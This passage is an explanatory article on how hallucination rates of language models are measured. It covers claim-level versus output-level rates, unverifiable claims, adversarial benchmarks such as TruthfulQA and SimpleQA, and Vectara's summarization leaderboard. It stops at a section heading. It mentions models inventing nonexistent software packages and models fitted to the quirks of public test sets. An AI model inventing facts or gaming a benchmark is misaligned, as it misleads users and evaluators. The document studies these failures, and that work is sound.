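# Measuring hallucination rates on adversarial test sets and setting a ceiling such as 2 percent

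## What a hallucination rate counts

In AI research, a hallucination is a statement that a language model makes without adequate support. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting likely continuations of a text, and a likely sentence can be wrong. Hallucinations can have serious consequences. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) describes a legal filing that cited court decisions an AI system had made up and led to sanctions.

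A hallucination rate measures how often a system makes unsupported statements. Developers publish these rates, and researchers use them to rank systems. A buyer or regulator can also set a maximum rate as a condition of acceptance, for instance that no more than 2 percent of a system's answers may contain an unsupported statement. No law or technical standard appears to prescribe 2 percent, so whoever picks that figure should justify it. The justification depends on what the rate is a percentage of, which varies considerably among published rates.

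### Outputs, claims and evidence

An output is one complete answer, summary or note that a system produces for one prompt. A claim is a single statement within an output that someone can check on its own. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, describe it as a "minimal, self-contained factual statement". The evidence base is the material used to check claims, which may be a supplied document, a cited source, a reference answer or the open web. An unsupported claim is one that the evidence base contradicts or does not confirm.

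An invented example shows the terms at work. Suppose that a system receives this short article:

> The city library in Lyon reopened on 3 March after nine months of repairs. The repairs cost 4.1 million euros, 600,000 more than the council had planned. The library now opens on Sundays.

The system returns this summary:

The library in Lyon reopened in March after nine months of repairs, which came in under budget. Visitor numbers have risen since.

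The summary is one output with five claims.

| Claim | Status against the article |
|---|---|
| The library reopened in March | Supported |
| The repairs took nine months | Supported |
| The work came in under budget | Contradicted |
| Visitor numbers have risen since the reopening | Unverifiable |
| Lyon lies on the Rhône | Unverifiable |

Whoever designs the check decides where one claim stops and the next begins. A checker who treated "reopened in March after nine months of repairs" as one claim would count four claims here instead of five. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, warn against reducing "X is likely true" to "X is true", since a model that hedged correctly would then be blamed for an assertion it never made. Software usually does the splitting, and it makes mistakes. In the legal benchmark of Das and colleagues, a legal expert accepted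 838 of 968 automatically extracted claims, or 86.6 percent.

### Support is not truth

The claim that Lyon lies on the Rhône is true but unsupported, because nothing in the article bears on it. It still counts against the summary because people read a summary to learn what a document contains, and a checker who has only the document cannot tell whether an added claim is true.

A summary can be true and still contradict its source. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that says "water is odorless" is then a hallucination, even though it is correct. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) uses the term "factual hallucinations" for content that is correct but that a reader cannot infer from the source. These are a minority of hallucinations,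 but not a negligible one. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), human raters checked hallucinated one-sentence summaries against the source document, Wikipedia and Google Search. In the system with the highest figure, an early model called BERTS2S, 7.8 percent of summaries were unfaithful to the document but factual. If one tester counted those summaries as hallucinations and another did not, their rates for that system would differ by 7.8 percentage points, nearly four times a 2 percent ceiling.

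Liu and colleagues trace much of the confusion in the field to researchers not stating what evidence they judge outputs against. In their example, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summarization would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one who works on general question answering would not. Liu and colleagues propose specifying three things before measuring: a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two conflict). Each claim in an output can then be labeled true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false, so an output with several false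 claims counts the same as an output with one.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, separates factuality from hallucination more strictly. It reserves "factuality" for correctness against an established outside authority, and "hallucination" for inconsistency with the model's input or training data. Hallucination is intrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the training data.

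Bang and colleagues illustrate the scheme with three examples. In the first, a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but contradicts the document, so it is an intrinsic hallucination. In the second, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked when the latest Summer Olympics were, and it answers Tokyo in 2021. By the end of 2024 this is wrong, but it agrees with the training data, so it is a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. The third example is an extrinsic hallucination, in which the model describes Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

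The Tokyo reply was not a hallucination, but it still fails a user who needed the current answer. The distinction is more useful to developers, because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer avoids a hallucination but gains no knowledge, whereas supplying it with up-to-date documents improves factuality.

The scheme has two difficulties. First, outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so Bang and colleagues test against Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. In practice, they measure agreement with Wikipedia. Second, the terms have an older usage, set out in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), which defines both kinds of hallucination relative to the source document. If an article reports that the US medicines regulator approved an Ebola vaccine, a summary stating that the regulator rejected it contains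 an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds a remark about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, contains an extrinsic one. The claim about the library's visitor numbers is therefore extrinsic in the older sense, but in HalluLens it would more naturally be intrinsic, because that category also includes content that the input does not support. As a result, two reported "extrinsic hallucination rates" may count largely different errors.

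### Two rates and the arithmetic between them

Suppose that a test produces n outputs, that output i contains kᵢ claims, and that uᵢ of these are unsupported. Two rates follow:

output-level rate = (number of outputs with uᵢ ≥ 1) / n

claim-level rate = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

A hallucination rate can be the share of outputs with at least one unsupported claim, or the share of all checked claims that are unsupported. The output rate is useful to someone who acts on an entire answer and wants to know how likely it is to contain a fault. The claim rate is useful to someone who has to correct the answers and wants to know how many faults there are. OpenAI has published both rates for its own models, and they differ widely.

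A simple model explains why. Let every output contain k claims, and let each claim be unsupported with probability p, independently of the others. One claim is sound with probability 1 − p. All k are sound with probability (1 − p)^k. The output-level rate is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Solving the formula for the claim-level rate gives a maximum of 1 − 0.98^(1/k) when the ceiling is 2 percent of outputs.

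| Claims per output | Output-level rate if 1 percent of claims are unsupported | Claim-level rate that a 2 percent output-level ceiling allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.40% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.04% |

A thorough answer to a legal question makes roughly 20 claims. At that length, a system that gets 99 percent of its claims right still gets at least one wrong in about one of every five or six answers. To keep such faulty answers under 2 percent, it can get only about one claim in a thousand wrong. The same ceiling allows a per-claim error rate about fifty times higher for a system that gives one-claim answers than for one that writes 50-claim memos.

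Das and colleagues report enough detail to check the independence assumption. They studied legal question-answering systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages and a language model writes an answer from them. One system combined a keyword search method, BM25, with the model GPT-5 and answered 149 questions on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Its answers averaged 17.9 claims, and the reported claim-level rate was 1.5 percent. From these figures, the formula gives an output-level rate of about 24 percent. The actual rate was 20.1 percent, or 30 of the 149 answers.

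The prediction is close only because it uses a rate of 1.5 percent. The 30 faulty answers contained 51 faulty claims, out of some 2,670 claims in all, which is 1.9 percent. Das and colleagues give each claim-level rate with a standard deviation across answers, which suggests that they averaged the share of faulty claims in each answer, giving short answers as much weight as long ones. With the pooled 1.9 percent, the formula predicts 29 percent, well above the observed rate. Part of the excess comes from the uneven length of the answers. The rest suggests that faulty claims cluster, so that an answer with one unsupported claim is more likely than average to have another.

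Other data also suggest that hallucinations cluster in particular responses, some more firmly than others. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three commercial tools with document-based queries and found hallucinations in 12 of the 40 responses. Four of the ten responses from Google's Gemini were faulty, with an average of four hallucinations in each. If errors were independent, that share of faulty responses would imply an average of at most about 1.3 in each, though ten responses is a very small sample. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, 60.4 percent of samples contained at least one non-factual claim, and 49.8 percent of the claims in those samples were non-factual. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because such figures could come from very short answers with independent errors as well as from answers that are bad throughout.

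Clustering matters for a ceiling because it makes it harder to infer the output-level rate from the claim-level rate, or the reverse. At 20 claims per output and a 1 percent claim-level rate, the output-level rate can lie anywhere between 1 percent, if every claim in the faulty outputs is unsupported, and 20 percent, if no output has more than one unsupported claim. Independence gives 18.2 percent, close to the top of that range, so the formula is reasonable for a cautious estimate but a poor substitute for counting. If the typical faulty output had four unsupported claims out of 20, a 2 percent output-level rate would correspond to 0.4 percent of claims, four times what the formula gives.

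### What to do with claims that nobody can verify

Without the sentence about the budget, the library summary no longer contradicts the article, but it still contains two claims that the article neither confirms nor refutes. Whether the summary counts as hallucinated then depends entirely on the rule for unverifiable claims, and researchers have adopted different rules.

Liu and colleagues would mark unverifiable claims as unknown and not count them automatically. Bang and colleagues, in their test of short factual questions, count unverifiable answers together with incorrect ones. They do this because they generate every question in this test from a Wikipedia page, so a checkable answer always exists and a model that gives an uncheckable one has failed. Das and colleagues report two versions, a loose one that counts every claim the evidence does not support and a strict one that counts only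 contradictions. For a summary that should stay within its source, the loose rule seems right, since an invented detail is unacceptable even if the source doesn't contradict it. The case is less clear for an open question with the web as evidence base, because a search may miss evidence that exists.

The effect on the number can be large. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had groups of six language-model agents answer questions while reading one another's replies, and then split their 31,608 outputs into 85,022 claims. Of these, 77,293 were supported, 5,540 hallucinated (by his definition, unsupported and incorrect) and 2,189 unverifiable for want of evidence. Three claim-level rates come out of these counts:

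- 6.5 percent, if unverifiable claims count as acceptable (5,540 of 85,022)
- 6.7 percent, if they drop out of the calculation altogether (5,540 of 82,833)
- 9.1 percent, if they count as unsupported (7,729 of 85,022)

The lowest and highest figures differ by 2.6 percentage points, which is more than a 2 percent ceiling would allow in total. Jamshidi's totals are adequate for this calculation, but his commentary on them should be read with care. He writes that questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, led to a larger fraction of unsupported claims than trivia questions did, but his counts give 8.3 percent for TruthfulQA and 10.3 percent for the trivia set.

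The gap between the loose and strict rules can be even larger when the rate is measured per output. One of the legal systems that Das and colleagues examined was GPT-5 with a different search component. Under the loose rule, 36.2 percent of its answers on the GDPR had at least one unsupported claim, compared with 5.3 percent under the strict rule. This suggests that most of the faulty answers went beyond the evidence without contradicting it.

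In several rows the strict rate is higher than the loose one, which should be impossible because every contradicted claim is also an unsupported claim. GPT-5 with keyword search, for example, has a loose rate of 8.3 percent and a strict rate of 16.6 percent on questions about Luxembourg's civil code. The definition used by Das and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, may explain this. They count a claim as hallucinated if it is incorrect and follows neither from the reference answer nor from any retrieved passage, and the values they report match the later study's loose claim-level rates. A claim that contradicts the reference answer but is supported by a retrieved passage would be left out of that count but could still be included in the strict one. If this is what happened, the two rates were measured against different evidence, and the fall from 36.2 to 5.3 percent is not due only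 to setting aside unverifiable claims.

The line between contradicted and unverifiable claims can also be hard to draw. Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, worked with claims from an academic research assistant that subject experts had labelled as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable. They found that when a claim contained information missing from the reference, annotators sometimes marked it as a contradiction and sometimes as unverifiable, with almost the same justification. The test set consisted of cases on which an expert and a model had already disagreed, so it overstates how inconsistent the labels would be in ordinary material. Still, such inconsistency can change a strict rate but not a loose one, because only the strict rate treats the two labels differently.

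### From a rate to a test

An adversarial test set is a set of prompts chosen or written because systems are likely to fail on them. For one such test in HalluLens, Bang and colleagues asked models to describe things that do not exist. They shuffled the words in the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make new names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and also invented businesses, events and products. Any information a model gives about these things is a hallucination. Of two models from 2024, GPT-4o treated the invented things as real in 42.3 percent of cases, and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B did so in 6.9 percent. These figures do not predict hallucination rates in ordinary use, where such questions are rare, but an adversarial set can expose a weakness that a sample of everyday questions would take much longer to reveal.

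The judge is the person or model that decides whether a claim has support. In HalluLens, a language model judged the short answers with 95.56 percent accuracy. On long answers, the automatic procedure agreed with human annotators in 76.8 percent of cases. In a subset that Bang and colleagues checked, 2.8 percent of the reference answers were wrong. These measurements are accurate enough to compare models whose hallucination rates run from 27 to 85 percent, but not to decide whether a system is above or below 2 percent, because the measurement errors are themselves larger than 2 percent.

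An abstention is a refusal to answer or a statement that the answer is not known. It contains no claim that could be unsupported, so the hallucination rate also depends on whether the denominator includes abstentions.

The ceiling is the highest hallucination rate a system may have and still be accepted. Whether a system meets it depends on all the choices above, starting with the unit counted. On the GDPR questions, the legal system that paired GPT-5 with keyword search would meet a ceiling of 2 percent of claims, but if the ceiling were 2 percent of outputs, its rate would be ten times too high.

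## TruthfulQA and SimpleQA: choosing questions that models get wrong

A hallucination rate depends on the questions as much as on the definitions. The questions in TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, two well-known adversarial test sets, were chosen partly because existing models had answered them wrongly. Both sets are now largely of historical interest. Newer models do too well on TruthfulQA for it to separate them, and researchers at Google have published a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. But newer sets still choose questions in the same way, which produces high error rates by design and makes it awkward to set a 2 percent ceiling on one of them.

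### TruthfulQA: popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wanted to know how often language models repeat things that people wrongly believe. They call such statements "imitative falsehoods", meaning false statements that are likely in the text a model learned from. If many web pages say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a program that predicts text well will tend to produce the same sentence. The set grew in three steps:

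1. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack.
2. They put each question to the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, several times with some randomness in the replies. They threw out the questions that it consistently got right, which left 437 "filtered" questions.
3. Drawing on that experience, they wrote 380 more questions that they expected people and models to get wrong, and kept these without trying them on GPT-3.

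TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, each with true and false reference answers and a source. The researchers judged the replies themselves. A reply passed if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed.

On TruthfulQA, the best model replied truthfully to 58 percent of the questions and a person with internet access to 94 percent, which gives output-level hallucination rates of 42 and 6 percent. The model was GPT-3, prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With the ordinary prompt, it was truthful only 20 percent of the time. The cautious prompt raised the share of replies that were both true and informative only from 18 to 21 percent, so most of the gain in truthfulness came from uninformative replies.

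The models might also have failed because the questions were oddly worded. To check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make a matched control that was an ordinary question of the same form. For example, GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies come from China but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies come from the United States. Larger models did better on the controls and generally worse on the originals, which is good evidence that the wording was not the main cause.

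The reference answers are less reliable. An outside checker who saw one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions disagreed with the researchers on 7 percent of them. Lin and colleagues attributed some of the disagreement to haste and revised 43 questions, but they still estimated that readers would dispute 2 to 6 percent of their evaluations. They doubted that anyone could get disagreement below 0.5 percent on informal questions of this kind.

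### SimpleQA: one indisputable answer

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tried to remove such disputes. Their set, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). OpenAI, where they worked, had human annotators write and check the questions:

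1. An annotator wrote a question and an answer, with a link to a supporting page. The question had to specify the kind of answer, for instance "which city" instead of "where", and the answer could not change over time.
2. The annotator then graded replies from four OpenAI models. If none was wrong, the annotator had to write a new question. For most of the work all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, GPT-3.5 took one of the places so that the set would include some easier questions.
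3. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. The question stayed only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two different websites.

As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that the grader had made a mistake in 15 cases and the annotator in 13. The other 28 were caused by faults in the questions, which is the basis for the estimate that about 3 percent of items are faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, some had reputable sources that contradicted each other, and some had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years.

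In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2 percent of the questions right and 60.8 percent wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9 percent right and 36.1 percent wrong, and did not attempt the rest. Wei and colleagues took the low Claude scores as a sign that the set was hard for strong models generally, not just for the OpenAI models used to build it. That is a reasonable check on difficulty, but it does not show that the comparison between the two companies' models is fair.

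### Saturation and replacement

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) list TruthfulQA among the sets that modern models have saturated, meaning scores are too high to tell the best models apart. SimpleQA was still hard, but they found it repetitive and partly wrong. It had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and almost a third of its answers were dates. As they cut it to 1,000 questions, they recorded the score of one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions. Gemini attempted nearly all of them, so its score is close to its accuracy on all questions.

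| After this step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Drop pages whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Correct or drop questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
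| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

In the last two steps, the builders' choices each shifted the score by about as much as an entire 2 percent ceiling. Accepting near-misses on numbers raised it by 1.9 points, with the same questions and the same model. Dropping 73 questions that several leading models all answered correctly then lowered it by 2.8 points.

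Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in September 2025, and GPT-5 came second with 52.3 percent. The models answered from memory. When Haas and colleagues allowed tools such as web search, models scored almost perfectly, so the set is of little use for measuring a product that looks things up.

Other benchmarks select questions in the same way. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of factual questions on topics many users ask about, with answers in Wikipedia, but it too keeps only those that are hard for models. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, followed the TruthfulQA procedure for Arabic. They started with 1,500 questions, kept those that tended to make models hallucinate, and then added others that they had not tried on any model, bringing the total to 827.

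A good score on short questions does not guarantee accuracy in longer texts. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions separately and as part of longer requests. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life. Correct and wrong answers also tended to come in runs, which can concentrate errors in particular outputs.

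### What filtering does to a score

Suppose models A, B and C each answer 1,000 candidate questions and get 100 wrong. A and B were trained on similar data, so they both miss 40 of the same questions. C's errors are unrelated to theirs, so it shares only 10 missed questions with each. A tester builds an adversarial set from the questions that one of the models got wrong.

| Model | Error rate on all 1,000 questions | On the 100 that A missed | On the 100 that B missed |
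|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The three models are equally reliable on the full pool, but on the set filtered against A, C looks ten times better than A and four times better than B. Comparisons over time are also misleading. A successor to A could correct all 100 old errors and make 100 new ones on other questions. The error rate would then fall from 100 percent to zero on the filtered set but stay at 10 percent on the full pool.

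Real filters are milder. Lin and colleagues removed only questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, and Wei and colleagues required just one wrong reply out of four. The effect is still visible in the TruthfulQA results. Lin and colleagues give each model's average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all 817 questions and for the 380 unfiltered ones. These two averages are enough to calculate the score on the 437 filtered questions.

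| Model | Unfiltered questions | Filtered questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (the filter's target) | 0.284 | 0.144 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.258 | 0.217 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.287 | 0.238 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.298 | 0.289 |

The target model scores about half as high on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones, a difference of 0.14. No other model in the study has a gap of more than 0.09. The researchers wrote the two groups of questions at different stages, so filtering may not explain the whole difference, but it is hard to see what else would have lowered the target model's score so much more than the others'.

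The filtering affects the study's best-known finding, that larger models are less truthful. Across all 817 questions, the truth score within the GPT-3 family falls with every increase in size. On the unfiltered questions alone, it falls up to 6.7 billion parameters and then rises slightly for the largest model. The general trend remains, but the largest GPT-3 scores lowest in its family only because of the questions filtered against it.

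The evidence from SimpleQA Verified is less clear. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, and two later Claude models scored about 4 points lower. These drops are consistent with a selection effect, since GPT-4o was used to choose the questions and the two Claude models are closely related to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is related to Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored half a point higher on the new set.

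*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports more direct evidence from experiments with 18 models. Filtering disproportionately affected models that shared a base with the filter model, and the models' ranking changed with the choice of filter model. Filtering also favored examples on which human annotators disagreed about the correct label.

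Simple arithmetic would predict that preference for disputed examples. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, and that the grader marks the model wrong on all 100. A model that errs on 10 percent of the 9,900 sound questions gets 990 of them wrong. A tester who keeps only the failures then has 1,090 questions, and 9.2 percent of them are faulty, up from 1 percent. If the model errs on only 2 percent of the sound questions, the tester keeps 298, and about a third of those are faulty. The better the model, the larger the faulty share of the filtered set. Wei and colleagues guarded against this by having the second annotator answer after the filtering, but about 3 percent of the remaining questions were still faulty.

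### Questions with no correct answer

A tester can do without a filter by asking questions that have no correct answer. A question may rest on a false premise, such as "Why did Einstein decline the Nobel Prize?" (he accepted it). It may be about something invented, such as the made-up animals and medicines in HalluLens. It may be one that nobody can answer, or it may leave out information needed to answer it. The right reply is an abstention, a correction or a request for more detail, so the tester needs no reference answer.

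In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of this kind, including false premises, unknown answers, underspecified questions and outdated information, and tested 20 models. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 percent worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, which reasoning models are explicitly trained on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a partial explanation: reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't.

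Questions about rare facts also provoke errors. A correct answer exists, but few texts mention it, so a model that does not abstain is likely to guess. SimpleQA relies mainly on such questions. Alansari and Luqman asked their contributors for both rare facts and unanswerable questions, and the benchmark HalluHard uses both niche and fabricated items. Rare facts bring back the problem of wrong reference answers, because with fewer sources, it is harder to check one against another.

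### Impossible programming tasks and their controls

If a test contains only questions without a correct answer, a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) dealt with this in *Refusing the Impossible*, a study of programming requests, by adding solvable controls. They wrote 270 requests that no program can satisfy. Some ask for an algorithm that a theorem rules out, and others name a software package that does not exist. Each comes with a note explaining why it is impossible. They made another 91 requests solvable with a small change, such as replacing the fictional package with a real one.

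They gave all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. On the impossible requests, 54 percent of the responses were hallucinations, which here means code that relies on something nonexistent or claims to do something it cannot. Another 31 percent were refusals, and the remaining 15 percent were sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name. On the controls, only 1 of 1,547 responses was a wrongful refusal. The models that refused impossible requests were therefore not refusing indiscriminately, which the impossible requests alone could not have shown.

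Individual models' hallucination rates ranged from 23 to 90 percent, but differences in the wording and type of request explained 34 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15 percent for differences between models. The models invented code 94 percent of the time when a request named a nonexistent package for npm, the main JavaScript package registry, but only 14 percent of the time when it misspelled a real package's name. Hallucination rates were 21 percentage points higher for requests phrased as routine documentation work than for casual questions.

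The overall rate of 54 percent therefore depends on the mix of questions. Weighting the published figures by the number of models gives rates of about 72 percent for nonexistent packages and features, 52 percent for theoretical impossibilities, and 17 percent for a mixed group that includes typos. The benchmark's builders could have produced almost any overall rate between 17 and 72 percent by changing the proportions. For this reason, Dasu and colleagues say that their absolute rates hold only for this benchmark.

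Larger models hallucinated less, especially on theoretical impossibilities. Models with up to 7 billion parameters hallucinated on 84 percent of those questions, compared with 32 percent for models with at least 80 billion. On questions about nonexistent packages and features, the rate fell only from 88 to 61 percent. Invented package names are also a security risk, because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and wait for programmers to install the package. The study tested no closed commercial models, so it does not show how well the leading ones would do.

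The scoring has two weak points. First, the judge was a language model. It agreed with human labels on 94 percent of a sample of 138 responses, but it labeled 5 of the 52 responses that the human had marked correct as hallucinations. It also found hallucinations in 5 percent of the responses to the solvable controls, and some of those may be false alarms. Second, the researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model used up its text allowance on reasoning and never answered, even though an empty response contains no unsupported claim. This added about five points to the rate of MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest rate.

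### Before attaching a ceiling

Anyone who wants to use such a set with a ceiling needs verified labels first. Let e be the share of questions with a faulty reference answer, r the system's real error rate on the sound questions, and s the share of faulty questions on which the grader marks the system wrong. The measured rate is then

(1 − e) × r + e × s

With 3 percent faulty questions, as in the original SimpleQA, the results are as follows.

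| Real error rate | No faulty question counts against the system | Half of them do | All of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% |

An estimated 3 percent of the questions are faulty, though that figure could be off by about one point in either direction because it comes from a sample of 1,000. At 3 percent, a system that never errs would fail a 2 percent ceiling if more than two thirds of the faulty questions counted against it. A system that errs 1 percent of the time could pass or fail depending on how often its answers happen to match the wrong ones in the key. People would also fail, since the grader marked 5.6 percent of the third SimpleQA annotator's answers wrong and the person who took TruthfulQA got 6 percent wrong.

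A tester can correct much of the error from faulty questions by hand. If a system gives 40 apparently wrong answers to 1,000 questions, the tester can check all 40 and discard the faulty questions. This does not catch a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference answer, so the tester also needs to check the reference answers before the test. If 0.2 percent of the questions are faulty, they can shift the result by at most 0.2 percentage points.

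A ceiling on hallucinations also needs a minimum score on solvable control questions. Without that minimum, a system could meet any ceiling by abstaining every time.

Some of the questions should stay private. TruthfulQA, SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and the programming benchmark all published their questions, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Haas and colleagues warn that higher SimpleQA scores might reflect models fitted to the quirks of the set rather than better recall. Invented names offer some protection, since older training data can't contain a correct solution for a fictional package. But once the list is public, a model can learn which names to refuse.

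Finally, the builders should state the construction rule in advance, including which models they filtered against and in what proportions they mixed the types of question. Without it, nobody can write new questions of the same difficulty or work out how a result relates to the rate in ordinary use. The rule should also exclude the system under test from the filtering. Haas and colleagues deliberately removed easy questions to leave developers room to improve, which makes sense for a research benchmark. But an acceptance test that keeps only the questions a system gets wrong can't measure how good the system is, because the error rate will be near 100 percent for any system.

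## Vectara's leaderboard: scores under 2 percent and a harder test set

A summarization test needs no answer key, because the judge compares each summary with the document it came from. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has used such a test since 2023 to rank language models by hallucination rate. On the original documents, many models scored below 2 percent. In November 2025 the company switched to a harder set, on which the best model initially scored 3.3 percent and several leading models scored above 10 percent. A rate near 2 percent therefore depends heavily on the documents. *FaithBench*, which had people check some of the same summaries by hand, found that it also depends on the judge.

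### How a summary gets its score

The model receives an article and an instruction to summarize it using nothing else. A classifier called HHEM then takes the article and summary together and returns a score between 0 and 1. According to Vectara's *HHEM v2*, a higher score means the summary is more likely to be consistent with the article. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of such summaries, which makes it an output-level rate.

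HHEM stands for Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, after Simon Hughes, who led its development. It is a small model trained only to decide whether an article supports a claim. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lists the downloadable version at 110 million parameters, far smaller than a leading chatbot. The article is the only evidence considered, so a claim that it neither confirms nor rules out counts as unsupported. Vectara's download page, *hallucination evaluation model*, gives an example. If the source says "I visited the United States", then "I visited Iowa" is a hallucination, but if the source says "I visited Iowa", then "I visited the United States" is consistent with it.

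Vectara leaves refusals out of both the hallucination count and the total used to calculate the rate. On the original leaderboard, any response of five words or fewer counted as a refusal, according to Tamber and colleagues. Vectara publishes an answer rate next to each hallucination rate to show how often a model declined. The test does not measure the quality of a summary, and Vectara acknowledges that a model that copied sentences from the article would get a perfect score.

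### The original set

The original set had about 1,000 documents. Their median length was about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer. *FaithBench* traces 37 percent of the documents to two fact-checking datasets, and most of the rest to summarization datasets. Some passages were adversarial. One mentioned the song "Hourglass", by the duo Disclosure, next to James Taylor's album *Hourglass*, and GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album.

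Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, a copy of Vectara's project page, shows the results from 12 August 2025. Twenty-five models had hallucination rates below 2 percent. A model from AntGroup had the lowest rate, 0.6 percent, followed by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Answer rate | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 100.0% | 65 words |
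| Kimi K2 | 1.1% | 89.5% | 73 words |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 1.4% | 99.3% | 96 words |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 99.6% | 84 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 99.7% | 78 words |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.2% | 98.2% | 107 words |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 4.9% | 99.7% | 84 words |
| OpenAI o3 | 6.8% | 100.0% | 78 words |

GPT-5 would pass or fail a 2 percent ceiling depending on how much reasoning the user allowed. GPT-3.5 Turbo would pass, while the much newer o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 would fail, so a low rate on this leaderboard did not indicate a generally capable model. Vectara makes the judge, and its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth at 0.9 percent.

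With about 1,000 documents, a rate of 0.7 percent means only about seven faulty summaries, and 2 percent means about 20. According to the project page, the rates are based on just the 831 documents that every model summarized, but that description must be out of date. GPT-4o's listed rate is 1.5 percent, and no whole number of summaries out of 831 rounds to that.

The rule on refusals can matter a lot for a model like Kimi K2, which declined to summarize about one document in ten. If it had hallucinated on a tenth of those documents, its rate over all documents would have been slightly above 2 percent instead of 1.1. That assumption may be too pessimistic, since Vectara attributes refusals to content filters that react to particular words, and the documents that trigger them are not necessarily harder to summarize.

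### The harder set

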